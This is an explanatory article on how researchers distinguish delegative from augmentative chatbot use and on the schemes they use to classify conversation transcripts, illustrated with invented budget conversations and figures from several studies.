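# Delegative and augmentative use of chatbots, and how to measure it from transcripts

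## What is the difference between delegating to a chatbot and using it to extend one's own work?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad ways. In delegative use, the user hands over a task, or most of the thinking in it, and takes the result. In augmentative use, the user keeps doing the task and uses the chatbot to learn something, check a step, or refine or extend their own work. Researchers in economics, education and human-computer interaction study the difference because it may affect the quality of the work, what people can later do unaided, and employment. Much of the large-scale evidence comes from Anthropic, which analyses records of conversations with its own chatbot, Claude.

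Two invented transcripts about a household budget show the contrast. In the first, a user called Ruth writes, "Make me a monthly budget spreadsheet. I take home $3,200, rent is $1,150, car insurance is $600 a year, and I'd like to save for a holiday." The chatbot returns a finished file with a dozen expense lines, $250 a month for the holiday, and formulas for the totals. Ruth replies "Perfect, thanks", and the conversation ends.

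In the second example, also invented, a user called Martin pastes in his own budget spreadsheet. "It says I have $410 left every month, but my account never does. I left out the car insurance because I only pay it in March. Is that the problem?" The chatbot explains that a yearly bill of $600 is $50 a month, which leaves him $360. Martin adds a row for yearly bills, then asks why the total at the bottom doesn't include it. The chatbot explains how a formula's range works, and Martin goes to correct the formula himself.

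Ruth's use is delegative and Martin's is augmentative. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that introduced such labels for Claude conversations, calls the two groups of behaviour "automative" and "augmentative" and divides them into five finer patterns. On the public page of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic explains the pair as a preference for delegating to Claude or collaborating with it. UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework*, which the university takes from Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, instead uses "delegation" to mean the skill of setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to engage with AI. Martin could be very good at delegation in this sense without handing any work over to a chatbot.

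### Four things that "delegation" runs together

A person can hand over four separate parts of a task: producing the output, deciding what it should be, checking it, and doing the thinking. In a budget, producing means filling in the cells and formulas. Deciding covers the categories, the amount for the holiday, and what counts as finished. Checking might mean comparing the totals with a bank statement. Thinking means reasoning through the problem, such as seeing that some money has to be set aside every month for a yearly bill. Ruth handed over the production, the thinking, and most of the decisions, and as far as the transcript shows, nobody checked the result. Martin kept nearly all of the task himself, but needed help with two pieces of reasoning.

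Most real conversations are harder to classify. A hypothetical third user, Joan, sends the chatbot a page of instructions for her budget spreadsheet: columns for planned and actual spending, the insurance spread over twelve months, savings listed above leisure, a warning in any month when spending passes 90% of income, and no categories beyond her own. The chatbot types every cell, but Joan has made every decision, and she checks the totals against last month's bank statement. Peter, a fourth user, types each figure himself, but he first asks the chatbot which categories to have and how much to put in each, and he follows its advice exactly. If we measured independence by who filled in the cells, we would wrongly conclude that Peter is more independent than Joan.

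In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) builds a theory around this point. Ru separates the "execution locus", meaning who carries out an operation, from "cognitive governance", meaning who sets the goal and the criteria, chooses the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgment. The theory covers both Joan's case and Peter's, since a person can let AI retrieve and calculate while keeping the judgment, or can do much of the work personally within a framing that the AI supplied. Measuring only how much someone uses AI misses this difference, because two people may each use it ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a core argument. Ru offers propositions to test and no original data, but several recent studies have found that the components do not always go together in practice.

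The clearest numbers on who does the work and who makes the decisions come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, a tool with which Claude edits files and runs commands by itself. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and what would count as done, but only about 20% of those on how to do it. Programmers may be unusual, since their tools and habits favour written specifications, but translation shows a similar gap. Anthropic (2026) measures autonomy separately in a report on "economic primitives", its name for simple measures of how people use Claude. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026), an article in the translation trade press, quotes the report's definition of autonomy as "the degree to which users delegate decision-making to Claude" and gives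 translation as an example, because Claude can write the text while the user keeps strong control.

Whether users check the AI's output is another separate question. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose in each of 392 trials whether to reject the AI's help, verify it or delegate fully. They verified in 58.7% of trials, rejected in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even in trials where they rated their trust as high, they verified or rejected 79.3% of the time. Ordinary chat windows don't present verification as an option, so everyday checking may well be rarer.

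People also say that they want a mixture of the two. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking travel and managing money. Of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could code, 48.0% described the AI acting on its own, 66.2% described it assisting or collaborating, and 25.6% described both. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". After adjusting for trust, prior use and other factors, the researchers found no tendency for people who wanted more collaboration on a task to want less automation of it, as would be expected if the two were opposite ends of a single scale. The respondents were judging imagined agents, though, and people who say they would approve each step may not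 do so when they are busy.

### Where the distinction comes from

The economic half of the idea is older than chatbots. Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In each task, a machine can substitute for labour by doing the work in the worker's place, or complement it by making the worker better at the task and so more valuable. Handa and colleagues take the contrast from a 2015 article by the economist David Autor, who argued that automating some tasks often increases the demand for human labour in others.

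In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's answers could be indistinguishable from a person's, and many researchers and companies have since made human-like AI their goal. Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, whereas people whose abilities the machines extend can still insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson accepts that both kinds of technology can raise productivity, but he worries about who receives the proceeds.

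Handa and colleagues apply this vocabulary from the labour market to single conversations, which changes its meaning. Economists use "automation" to describe what happens to the demand for a kind of work, whereas in a chat it describes how one request went. Handa and colleagues note that automating a simple task can itself enhance a person's abilities when the task is part of a larger piece of work that the person directs. For example, a bookkeeper who has a chatbot lay out a table, and uses the time saved to work on a client's tax problem, has delegated in the chat and arguably augmented the job.

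Education research reached a similar distinction by asking what a learner gains from seeking help. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, argued against a tradition that saw asking for help as a sign of dependence or even incompetence, and focused on what pupils ask for rather than whether they ask. In executive help-seeking, the pupil wants someone else to solve the problem and cares mainly about the finished product. In instrumental help-seeking, the pupil wants only enough help to solve the problem alone, typically a hint or an explanation. Nelson-Le Gall wrote that some problems call for executive help, and that the harm comes from continued reliance on others for more than the learner needs. By that standard, Ruth's request may have been sensible if she only wanted a budget and had no wish to learn how spreadsheets work.

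The concept of executive help fits chatbot use well, but not perfectly. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* defines it by the pupil's intention, and a chat log contains only words. Sometimes the words make the intention clear, as in the sample executive request in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" The same paper notes that chatbots typically provide complete explanations, much like the final hint in older tutoring software, which gives the answer. A pupil can therefore ask for a hint and receive the solution. A long exchange doesn't prove that the user is doing the work either. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) raises the possibility that students who send many prompts are using the chatbot as an easy source of executive help, getting the answer piece by piece.

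Later researchers have applied the classroom distinction to adults and to working skills. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) study how adults solving game puzzles divide the reasoning with a general-purpose assistant. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, brings the two traditions together. In Yao's "substitute" mode the tool replaces the learner's practice, and in the "complement" mode it explains, hints and checks while the learner keeps practising. Both modes can produce the same polished code, so a reader can't tell from the code alone how much its author has learned. Yao also accepts that a person can delegate a task and still learn from it by reviewing and criticising the result. Ruth, for example, might have gone through her file formula by formula that evening and understood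 it better than Martin understands his.

### Over-reliance and job automation

Delegation is a way of working, whereas over-reliance is a mistake that can happen in both delegative and augmentative conversations. By the usual definition, set out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If Ruth's file had listed the $600 insurance bill as a monthly cost and she had used it anyway, she would have over-relied. With the correct $50 in that cell, an otherwise identical conversation would contain no over-reliance. Martin would have over-relied in an augmentative conversation if the chatbot had told him that his total already included the new row when it did not, and he had believed it.

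*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as any reliance beyond what a model's capabilities warrant, which includes inappropriately delegating decisions as well as accepting wrong answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but it makes some delegation over-reliance by definition. If over-reliance means only accepting wrong answers, researchers can still ask how often people who delegate do so. To find out, they need to know which outputs were wrong, and a label for the mode of use doesn't include that information. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes users who accept everything from a highly accurate system as merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect.

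Job automation differs even more from delegation. In Anthropic's terms, Ruth's conversation would count as "automation", but she was doing her own household accounts, and no bookkeeper lost work. Handa and colleagues screened their sample for conversations that might involve an occupational task, and 23% of those that remained were still not work. What delegation in chats implies for employment is a separate question with its own evidence.

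### A label for a conversation, and who assigns it

"Delegative" primarily describes a conversation, and it describes a person only if the pattern recurs across their conversations. A person's use is likely to vary by task. Someone might hand a budget over to the chatbot one day and argue with it over every line of a wedding speech the next. Wheeler and colleagues asked each respondent to judge one scenario in each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task), the average preference ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel.

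People may delegate or extend their own work even when the task is the same. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rated 249,834 Claude.ai conversations on a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. Spreadsheet creation was among the tasks users delegated most, but only 42.9% of those conversations fell in the two levels where the AI did most or all of the work. The researchers conclude that users decide "conversation by conversation" how much control to keep. However, their data were aggregated into clusters of conversations, so they observed variation within a task, not individual users switching between modes, though such switching is a plausible explanation.

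Studies of this size depend on transcripts and classifiers. A transcript is the written record of a conversation, with the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in order. It leaves out anything done outside the chat, so if Ruth spent an hour correcting her file afterwards, her transcript would look the same. In this field, a classifier is usually a language model that receives a transcript with written instructions and returns a label or a rating. Handa and colleagues used Claude as the classifier, through an Anthropic tool called Clio that reports only aggregated results, to sort a million conversations from a single week of December 2024 by how the user and Claude had worked together. The label can depend heavily on the instructions. A classifier told to sort conversations by who produced the spreadsheet will group Joan with Ruth, while one told to sort them by who made the decisions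 will group her with Martin.

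## How is a whole conversation labelled as one or the other?

Researchers at Anthropic, Stanford, OpenAI and Microsoft have each written instructions for classifying chatbot use. Some are based on the pattern of the exchange, and others on how many decisions the chatbot made, what the user did with the answer, or what kind of help the user wanted.

### The five collaboration modes

Handa and colleagues gave their classifier a whole conversation and asked it to identify the "primary collaboration pattern", paying attention to how the person structured requests and engaged with the chatbot. The classifier wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then chose one of five modes, which the researchers sorted into two groups.

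| Mode | What the user does | Illustration | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the complete task with minimal interaction | Asks for a document in a different format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Goes back and forth until the task is done, mainly passing on feedback from the environment | Reports an error in a Python script, then a different error after the fix | Automation |
| Task iteration | Goes back and forth, refining what the chatbot produced | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
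| Learning | Seeks understanding or an explanation, not a finished task | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has the chatbot check or improve the user's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query they wrote is right | Augmentation |

If a conversation contains several patterns, the classifier must choose the most frequent one. If it is unsure or has too little context, it must answer "None", and the researchers told it to do so "liberally". That answer seems to be rare, since only 3% of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample fell outside the two groups.

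The frequency rule can miss the most important request. Suppose a student asks five questions about the causes of the First World War and then writes, "Now turn all that into a 1,500-word essay." Five of the six requests seek an explanation, so the rule would class the conversation as learning, and therefore as augmentation, even though the student asked the chatbot to write the essay.

Handa and colleagues describe the automation group as AI executing tasks "with minimal human involvement". This description fits directive conversations easily, but it fits feedback loops only if "involvement" means contributing ideas, because the user may send many messages. In a typical feedback loop, the user runs the code and pastes back the error, reporting what happened without expressing a view about what the result should be like. A user who asks for concrete metrics in a marketing strategy does express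 such a view, which is presumably why task iteration counts as augmentation. Learning and validation count as augmentation on the assumption that the user leaves with a better understanding or an improved version of their own work.

### Ten error messages and one explanation

This grouping looks odd at first because someone who spends an afternoon pasting ten error messages into the chat counts as automating, while someone who asks once how neural networks work and skims the answer counts as augmenting.

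The label is reasonable for pasted error messages. Users can copy an error without understanding the bug, and tools such as Claude Code can run a program and read the error without the user's help. If software can do the user's part of the exchange equally well, the user wasn't contributing much to the solution. But a programmer who works out and reports that the program fails only on empty files has done part of the diagnosis, and the definition of a feedback loop doesn't distinguish such a finding from a pasted error.

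The label for explanations is harder to defend, because a request for an explanation doesn't show that the user is keeping any task of their own. Among the tasks with the highest proportion of learning conversations, Handa and colleagues list "Explain and analyze martial law implementation and impacts" and "Offer gastroenterology and digestive health advice". The first reads like an essay question, and a student who copies the reply into an assignment has delegated the assignment, or in Nelson-Le Gall's terms has sought executive help. Some people who ask about digestion may want to learn how the gut works, but many probably have a stomach ache and want to know what to do about it, in which case they leave most of the thinking to the chatbot. The task names summarise groups of conversations, so we can't tell from them how many users were learning anything.

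Because transcripts leave out later editing, Handa and colleagues think the true proportion of augmentation could be higher than their figure. But not seeing what users do afterwards can also hide delegation, as with the copied essay answer. We can't tell from the transcripts alone which error is larger.

Anthropic's 2025 instructions reserve the feedback loop for feedback "from the environment", such as an error message, but its later descriptions are looser. In January 2026, Anthropic described the feedback loop as users automating tasks and giving Claude feedback as needed. Its June 2026 report gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the 2025 wording, that request would be task iteration, because the user is refining the output to their own taste. The later descriptions are written for readers, and the classifier's instructions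 may not have changed. Still, an outside researcher who built a classifier from the June example would count a lot of ordinary editing as automation.

Martin's budget conversation could be labelled either way. He presents a file that gives the wrong result, receives a diagnosis, makes a change and comes back with a new symptom. The Python example in the table follows the same sequence, but Martin asks why the total is wrong and makes each correction himself. If the classifier gives more weight to the sequence of events than to how he phrases his questions, it will label the conversation a feedback loop, which puts it in the automation group with Ruth's.

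### Rating how much the chatbot decides

In January 2026, Anthropic introduced an AI autonomy rating, which measures how much decision-making users hand to Claude. A classifier rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). It writes out its reasoning before giving the rating, because Anthropic found that this substantially improved its performance.

The autonomy rating helps distinguish a case like Joan's from Ruth's. Both conversations are directive, but Joan made the decisions herself, whereas Ruth left most of them to the chatbot, so Ruth's should get a clearly higher rating.

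In the June 2026 data, calculations, translations and answers to questions had the lowest autonomy ratings. Apps, websites, games and presentations had the highest, since they require a choice among many possibilities. Anthropic describes the scale as running from active collaboration to full delegation, but the rating mixes how much there is to decide with how much of it the user leaves to Claude, which is a weakness in a measure of delegation. A translation scores low because the original text largely determines the answer, whether or not anyone supervises the work. A person who pastes in a contract and sends the French version to a client unread would score near the bottom, despite not having collaborated at all. Another person might argue with Claude over every page of a website and score higher, because a website involves so many small choices.

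Comparisons within one kind of output reduce this problem. In June, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions with conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, another of its agentic products. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap to a different mix of outputs and about two-thirds to users delegating more on the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are probably unusual, but the comparison holds the type of task roughly constant.

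An average over a broad category is much less informative. Software development and help with everyday personal tasks both averaged about 3.5 in the January report, close to the overall mean. A set of conversations could average 3.5 because most scored 3 or 4, or because most scored 2 or 5.

### The Human Agency Scale

The Human Agency Scale approaches the same question from the human's side. Yijia Shao and a partly different team introduced it in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which work tasks AI agents might automate or augment, with 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts as participants. For their 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues turned the scale into a question about transcripts, and Anthropic ran it on Claude.ai conversations. The question asks for the level of human agency and control in completing the task, and the classifier can choose among these levels:

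- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input for the best performance.
- H3: the AI and the human form an equal partnership that outperforms either alone.
- H4: the AI requires human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as automation, and H3 to H5 as augmentation. A sixth option covers conversations where none of these five applies.

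The Stanford researchers couldn't read the Claude conversations, so their examples come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the H1 example, a user made a one-sentence request for a story, and the chatbot decided the plot, the pacing and the prose. In the H2 example, a user asked how the director Ari Aster would remake the silent film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari* and then requested three scenes. The H3 example is a conversation about a Rick Ross song. The chatbot suggested that a sampled recording might have used an ARP Odyssey synthesizer, and the user answered that it sounded more like a Minimoog. The researchers found no conversation that clearly represented H5.

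A classifier can mislabel finished conversations because most of the levels are worded in terms of what the AI needs, whereas the question is about what the human controlled. Ruth's chatbot could not have known her income or her rent, so it did "require human input", and a literal reading puts her conversation at H4. The intended answer is surely H2, since she supplied four facts and left the rest to the chatbot. Almost any request about a person's own circumstances depends on some facts from that person. It would be useful to know how many of the conversations rated H4, which were 72% of the total, involved people who gave a few details and then delegated.

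H3 raises a separate problem, because a transcript shows only what the person and the chatbot did together. To know that they did better together than either could have done alone, a coder would need to see what each could do alone. In the synthesizer conversation, the classifier can detect that both sides contributed knowledge, which is a weaker criterion and probably the one it applies.

The researchers' example for H4 is borderline. The user pasted in a passage of self-help advice, followed by a long "jailbreak", a prompt meant to make the chatbot ignore its rules. The user then asked for a complete step-by-step guide to finding their authentic self. Shao and colleagues explain the rating by saying that the user supplied extensive material and repeatedly controlled the direction and form of the replies. But the chatbot wrote the entire guide, and most of the pasted material was about how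 the chatbot should behave, with very little about the user's identity. Someone rating conversations by who did the thinking could easily put this one at H2.

### What the user does with the answer

Shao and colleagues also had the classifier judge how the user "engages with and adopts" the AI's output. Direct use means the user appears to take the output as it is, without follow-up questions or changes, perhaps thanking the chatbot. Understanding means asking for explanations or further details but not yet modifying anything. Adapting means changing the output significantly to suit one's own context, possibly through further exchanges with the chatbot. Critiquing means finding fault with the output and asking for targeted changes, and rejecting means visibly disengaging.

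This scheme distinguishes what a user asks for from how they respond to the result. A user might ask for a whole report in one sentence and then criticise it paragraph by paragraph. The opening would suggest delegation, but the conversation would count as critique. Recording the user's response is useful to anyone interested in oversight.

Many users send nothing after the reply, so the transcript doesn't show what they did with it. Shao and colleagues' example of direct use is the same one-sentence story request that illustrates H1. The chatbot delivers the story and the conversation ends. The user may have used the story unchanged, rewritten half of it, or disliked it and left. Because rejection counts only if it is visible in the transcript, a user who gives up silently is labelled a direct user. Shao and colleagues note that later edits probably make unmodified use less common than their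 figures suggest, and silent abandonment is another reason to think so.

Their example of adaptation shows the opposite problem. A user asked for a comic video script about "the NK", and the chatbot wrote one about North Korea. The user replied, "NK as in Night King", the *Game of Thrones* villain, and the chatbot wrote a new script. Shao and colleagues code this as adaptation, but the user only cleared up a misunderstanding in five words, and the chatbot did all the rewriting. Adaptation was the most common way users treated output in their data, and they conclude that users "transform and interrogate output rather than copy it". That conclusion is weaker if many of the adaptations were clarifications like this one.

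Adaptation is also hard to distinguish from critique. The researchers' example of critique is a user who wanted memes for a cryptocurrency casino. The user objected that the chatbot had misunderstood a particular meme, explained how the format works and got a corrected version. The *Game of Thrones* fan also corrected the chatbot, but more briefly. Handa and colleagues would probably label both conversations as task iteration, so anyone comparing the two schemes may want to merge adapt and critique first.

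### Schemes from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, sorts use into asking, doing and expressing, based on what the user wants. Asking, in the definition National Review quotes, means seeking information or clarification "to inform a decision". Doing means wanting the chatbot to produce something. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives plans, writing and code as examples of doing, and describes expressing as idle conversation, reflection or playing a role.

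These labels apply to individual messages, so the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports the results as shares of all messages. A single conversation can contain all three kinds of message, and a conversation with forty messages affects the totals far more than one with two. To label a whole conversation this way, a researcher would have to add a rule, such as using the first message's label or the most common one.

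Doing corresponds only loosely to delegation, and asking to augmentation. Joan's page of instructions is a doing message, although she made every decision. Peter's messages were all asking, yet he left most of the thinking to the chatbot. The phrase "to inform a decision" allows for this mismatch. With the same message, "Which of these two flats should I rent?", a user can request information to weigh against other considerations or hand over the decision by simply renting the flat that the chatbot recommends.

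The schemes also differ on requests for corrections, such as "Check my covering letter and fix anything that's wrong." Handa and colleagues would probably call this validation, and therefore augmentation, because the user wrote the letter. Under OpenAI's definitions it looks more like doing, because the user wants a corrected text back.

Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) describes each conversation in two ways, where other schemes use one. The user's goal is the work activity the person is trying to accomplish, and the AI's action is the work activity the chatbot performs. Ruth wanted a budget prepared and the chatbot prepared one, so her goal and its action match. Martin wanted a budget that worked, but the chatbot mostly explained yearly bills and spreadsheet formulas, so the two differ. When they match, the AI is doing the activity for the user, and when they differ, it is typically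 supporting the user by explaining or advising.

A practical advantage of this separation is that a coder doesn't need to estimate how "involved" the human was. Its weakness as a measure of delegation is that it doesn't record who made the decisions. Ruth and Joan would get identical codes, since both wanted a budget and the chatbot built one for each. Peter's chatbot gave advice, so his goal and its action would differ, and he would look like Martin.

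### The two budget conversations under every scheme

On the most natural reading, every scheme labels Ruth's conversation delegative and Martin's augmentative, but the schemes differ on conversations like Joan's. Four codes place hers with Ruth's: her collaboration mode is directive, her treatment of the output looks like direct use (she checked it against her bank statement outside the chat), her message is coded as doing, and her goal matches the chatbot's action. But two codes place it with Martin's, because the chatbot had little autonomy and Joan led the work from start to finish, which suggests H4.

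Even the labels for Ruth's and Martin's conversations are not entirely certain. The codes in the table come from comparing the two conversations with the definitions, without running the classifiers. The last column gives an alternative reading that a careful coder might defend.

| Scheme | Ruth | Martin | Where coders or schemes could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration mode | Directive: automation | Validation or learning: augmentation | Martin returns with a new symptom, as in a feedback loop, which would make his use automation |
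| AI autonomy, 1 to 5 | About 4: the chatbot chose most categories and the holiday savings | 1 or 2: simple arithmetic and questions with a definite answer | Ruth might get a 3, because she fixed her income, rent and insurance |
| Human Agency Scale | H2: automation | H4: augmentation | Read literally, H4 fits Ruth too, since the chatbot needed her figures |
| Treatment of output | Direct use | Understand | Martin could count as adapting, because he built the advice into his own file |
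| Asking, doing, expressing | Doing | Asking | "Perfect, thanks" is a separate message and fits neither asking nor doing |
| User's goal and AI's action | Same: preparing a budget | Different: he corrects a budget, the chatbot explains | The chatbot also worked out Martin's monthly insurance cost, which is part of budgeting |

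## What can single turns and single decisions show that a whole-conversation label cannot?

A single label for a conversation loses information whenever someone delegates one part of a task and keeps another, as Joan and Peter both did with their budgets. So several research groups have coded smaller units, such as a message, a decision, or the moment a user pastes an answer into a document.

### Coding what each message does

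A dialogue act is the function of an utterance in a conversation, such as asking for the solution or thinking aloud. Li and colleagues coded the dialogue acts of adults solving Connect Four and Othello puzzles with a chatbot coach. They adapted a scheme for tutoring dialogues, adding "solution request" because the original had no student act for openly asking for the answer. Three language models split each message into clauses and assigned every act that applied, and a majority vote decided each act. Six acts occurred in the transcripts.

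| Dialogue act | What the user does | Example | Share of turns, Connect Four | Share of turns, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think aloud | States their own reasoning or plan | "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three" | 36% | 31% |
| Common ground question | Proposes a move and asks for a verdict | "Is column 3 good?" | 38% | 38% |
| Solution request | Asks for the move without proposing one | "What should I do now?" | 38% | 28% |
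| Knowledge deficit question | Asks about a rule, a concept or the board | "are there any threats on the board?" | 8% | 17% |
| Conversational acknowledgment | Thanks the chatbot or accepts its reply | "Thank you" | 13% | 17% |
| Metacomment | Comments on their own understanding or the exchange | "I don't quite follow" | 5% | 10% |

Common ground questions and solution requests can differ by only a few words, but the difference changes what the chatbot does. Li and colleagues rewrote real messages and replayed both versions with the same board and conversation history. For example, they changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" Rewriting proposals as open requests raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. A label for the whole conversation would probably be the same for both versions.

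To compare users, Li and colleagues calculate the prevalence of each act:

prevalence = (the user's turns that contain the act ÷ all of the user's turns) × 100

Suppose a user called Clara is deciding what to do about her debts. A coder might label her five messages like this, if we stretch "solution request" from moves in a game to any answer or finished text:

| Clara's message | Dialogue acts |
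|---|---|
| "I have $2,000, a card debt at 22% and a car loan at 6%. I'd pay the card first because it costs me more. Is that right?" | Think aloud, common ground question |
| "Can a lender charge me for paying early?" | Knowledge deficit question |
| "OK, thanks." | Conversational acknowledgment |
| "I'm paid on the 25th and rent goes out on the 1st, so I'm always short just before payday. Which day should I pay the card?" | Think aloud, solution request |
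| "Write to the card company and ask for a lower rate." | Solution request |

Clara thinks aloud in two of her five messages, so the prevalence of thinking aloud is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Solution requests also come to 40%, and the other three acts to 20% each. The total is 140% because two messages contain two acts. A classifier that had to choose one collaboration mode for the whole conversation would have no obvious choice, and its label would miss either the reasoning Clara did herself or the letter she delegated.

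A solution request isn't always plain delegation. In her fourth message, Clara asks for the answer but also supplies the constraint it has to meet. One Connect Four player similarly asked for the best slot and added, "I can see a couple of risks, particularly on the left hand side". Li and colleagues measured how often solution requests came with this kind of reasoning. Half of Clara's requests did. In Connect Four, the share was only 8.6% among participants who later played well without the chatbot, and 1.4% among the rest.

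The order of messages matters too. One Othello player wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and a single label is enough to describe that conversation. Another player sent nine messages; seven contained thinking aloud (78%) and one was a solution request (11%). This player asked "where should i go then" only after proposing a move, defending it, and learning from the chatbot that diagonals count. Prevalence shows that the player rarely asked for a solution, but not that the request followed a failed attempt.

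Thinking aloud is a very broad category. The second player's "ok ill go for c8" counts towards the 78%, although it contains a decision and no reason for it. A third player's plan for how many more turns to take with the chatbot also got the label, although it had little to do with the position on the board. Li and colleagues grouped think-aloud messages by the replies they tended to receive. In one group, players asked why something had happened or what would follow from a move, and in another they named a square and asked for approval. The odds of the chatbot replying with the best move were 6.7 times as high for the requests for approval as for other thinking aloud. A user can therefore state a thought and still leave the decision to the chatbot.

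Prevalence is also unstable in short conversations. The Connect Four participants sent fewer than three messages each on average, so one message could easily change a person's score by 33 or 50 percentage points. For Othello, the researchers required at least five messages. The formula also gives every message the same weight. If Clara had not said thanks, her prevalence of thinking aloud would have risen from 40% to 50%, though she would have done the same amount of thinking.

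### Who made each decision?

Coding messages works less well when the AI does a lot between them. In an agentic session, Claude might choose a file format, write a function and run a test without the user mentioning any of these. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions therefore used the decision as its unit. A classifier read each session in three steps:

1. It listed all the meaningful decisions.
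2. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

Every session then had two scores, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

Imagine a teacher who asks Claude to build a web page for a school's lost property. The teacher decides that every item needs a photo, that nobody should have to log in, that items disappear after 60 days, and that the page isn't finished until it works on a phone. Claude decides to list the newest items first. The teacher has therefore made four of the five planning decisions, or 80%. The teacher also asks for all the code to be in one file, while Claude chooses the programming language, how to shrink the photos, how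 to store the dates, and which commands to use to test the page. The teacher has therefore made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

If we pooled all ten decisions, the teacher's share would be 50%. Someone who chose half of the features and half of the code would get the same score, though they worked very differently. Reporting the planning and execution shares separately preserves this difference. The gap between the two shares is large in practice, with the averages given earlier at about 70% for planning and 20% for execution.

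These averages depend on what the classifier treats as a meaningful decision. A count gives the teacher's rule about logins the same weight as the order of the list, although the rule affects who can see the page. Decisions are also hard to attribute when the AI proposes something and the user agrees. Peter approved every category in his budget, but the chatbot had thought of them, so a classifier could reasonably credit either Peter or the chatbot.

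Anthropic also measured how much Claude did after each prompt, which requires no judgment about who decided what. A typical session had about four rounds, each starting with a prompt from the user. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. These actions included reading files, editing code and running commands. Claude also wrote about 2,400 words per round.

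The number of actions Claude takes per prompt is related to who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But since even users who made most of the execution decisions set off chains of about eight actions, a long chain doesn't prove that the user has stopped directing the work. It may only mean that the user gave detailed instructions. Users Anthropic rated as more expert set off longer chains.

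The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person was there to send prompts. Anthropic notes that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those runs, at least once the work has started, so the 70% and 20% are probably not averages for all Claude Code use.

### How people ask, and how they use the answer

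Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, followed the chatbot's reply beyond the transcript by recording students' code editor as well as their chat. They coded how students sought help separately from how they used the response, with three modes for each:

| Mode | Seeking help | Using the response |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Signals that help is needed, for instance by pasting in the instructions or asking for the code | Accepts the response as given: copies it, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
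| Active | Specifies what help is needed, such as the meaning of one error message | Analyses the response: corrects a draft, customises the code, or asks for clarification |
| Constructive | Decides how the help should come: asks for a hint or an example, or offers a hypothesis to confirm | Adapts the response: experiments with it, or writes something new from the advice |

Combining the two codes gives nine patterns. Ruth's pattern would be passive on both, as far as her transcript shows. Peter's use of the answer would also count as passive, because the scheme treats retyping like copying.

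Jin and colleagues applied the codes to segments. Each segment was a run of consecutive messages about the same piece of knowledge, plus the accompanying edits. Their data came from 79 university students who had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application with a chatbot's help. The students produced 1,362 chat messages and 2,708 logged edits, which the researchers divided into 427 segments and labelled by hand.

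In 44% of segments, students were passive both in asking and in using the answer. They often copied the assignment's instructions into the chat and pasted the reply straight into the editor. But in 46% of segments, the way students asked differed from the way they used the answer. One student repeatedly gave the chatbot the task instructions word for word, then used its responses to write the code independently. Raters would have labeled this delegation if they had looked only at the request, and would have missed how little the student had put into asking if they had looked only at the code.

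Students who asked more actively also tended to use the answers more actively, but the association was very weak (0.092, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). This is a good reason to code both stages, since how a student asks is a poor predictor of how they will use the answer.

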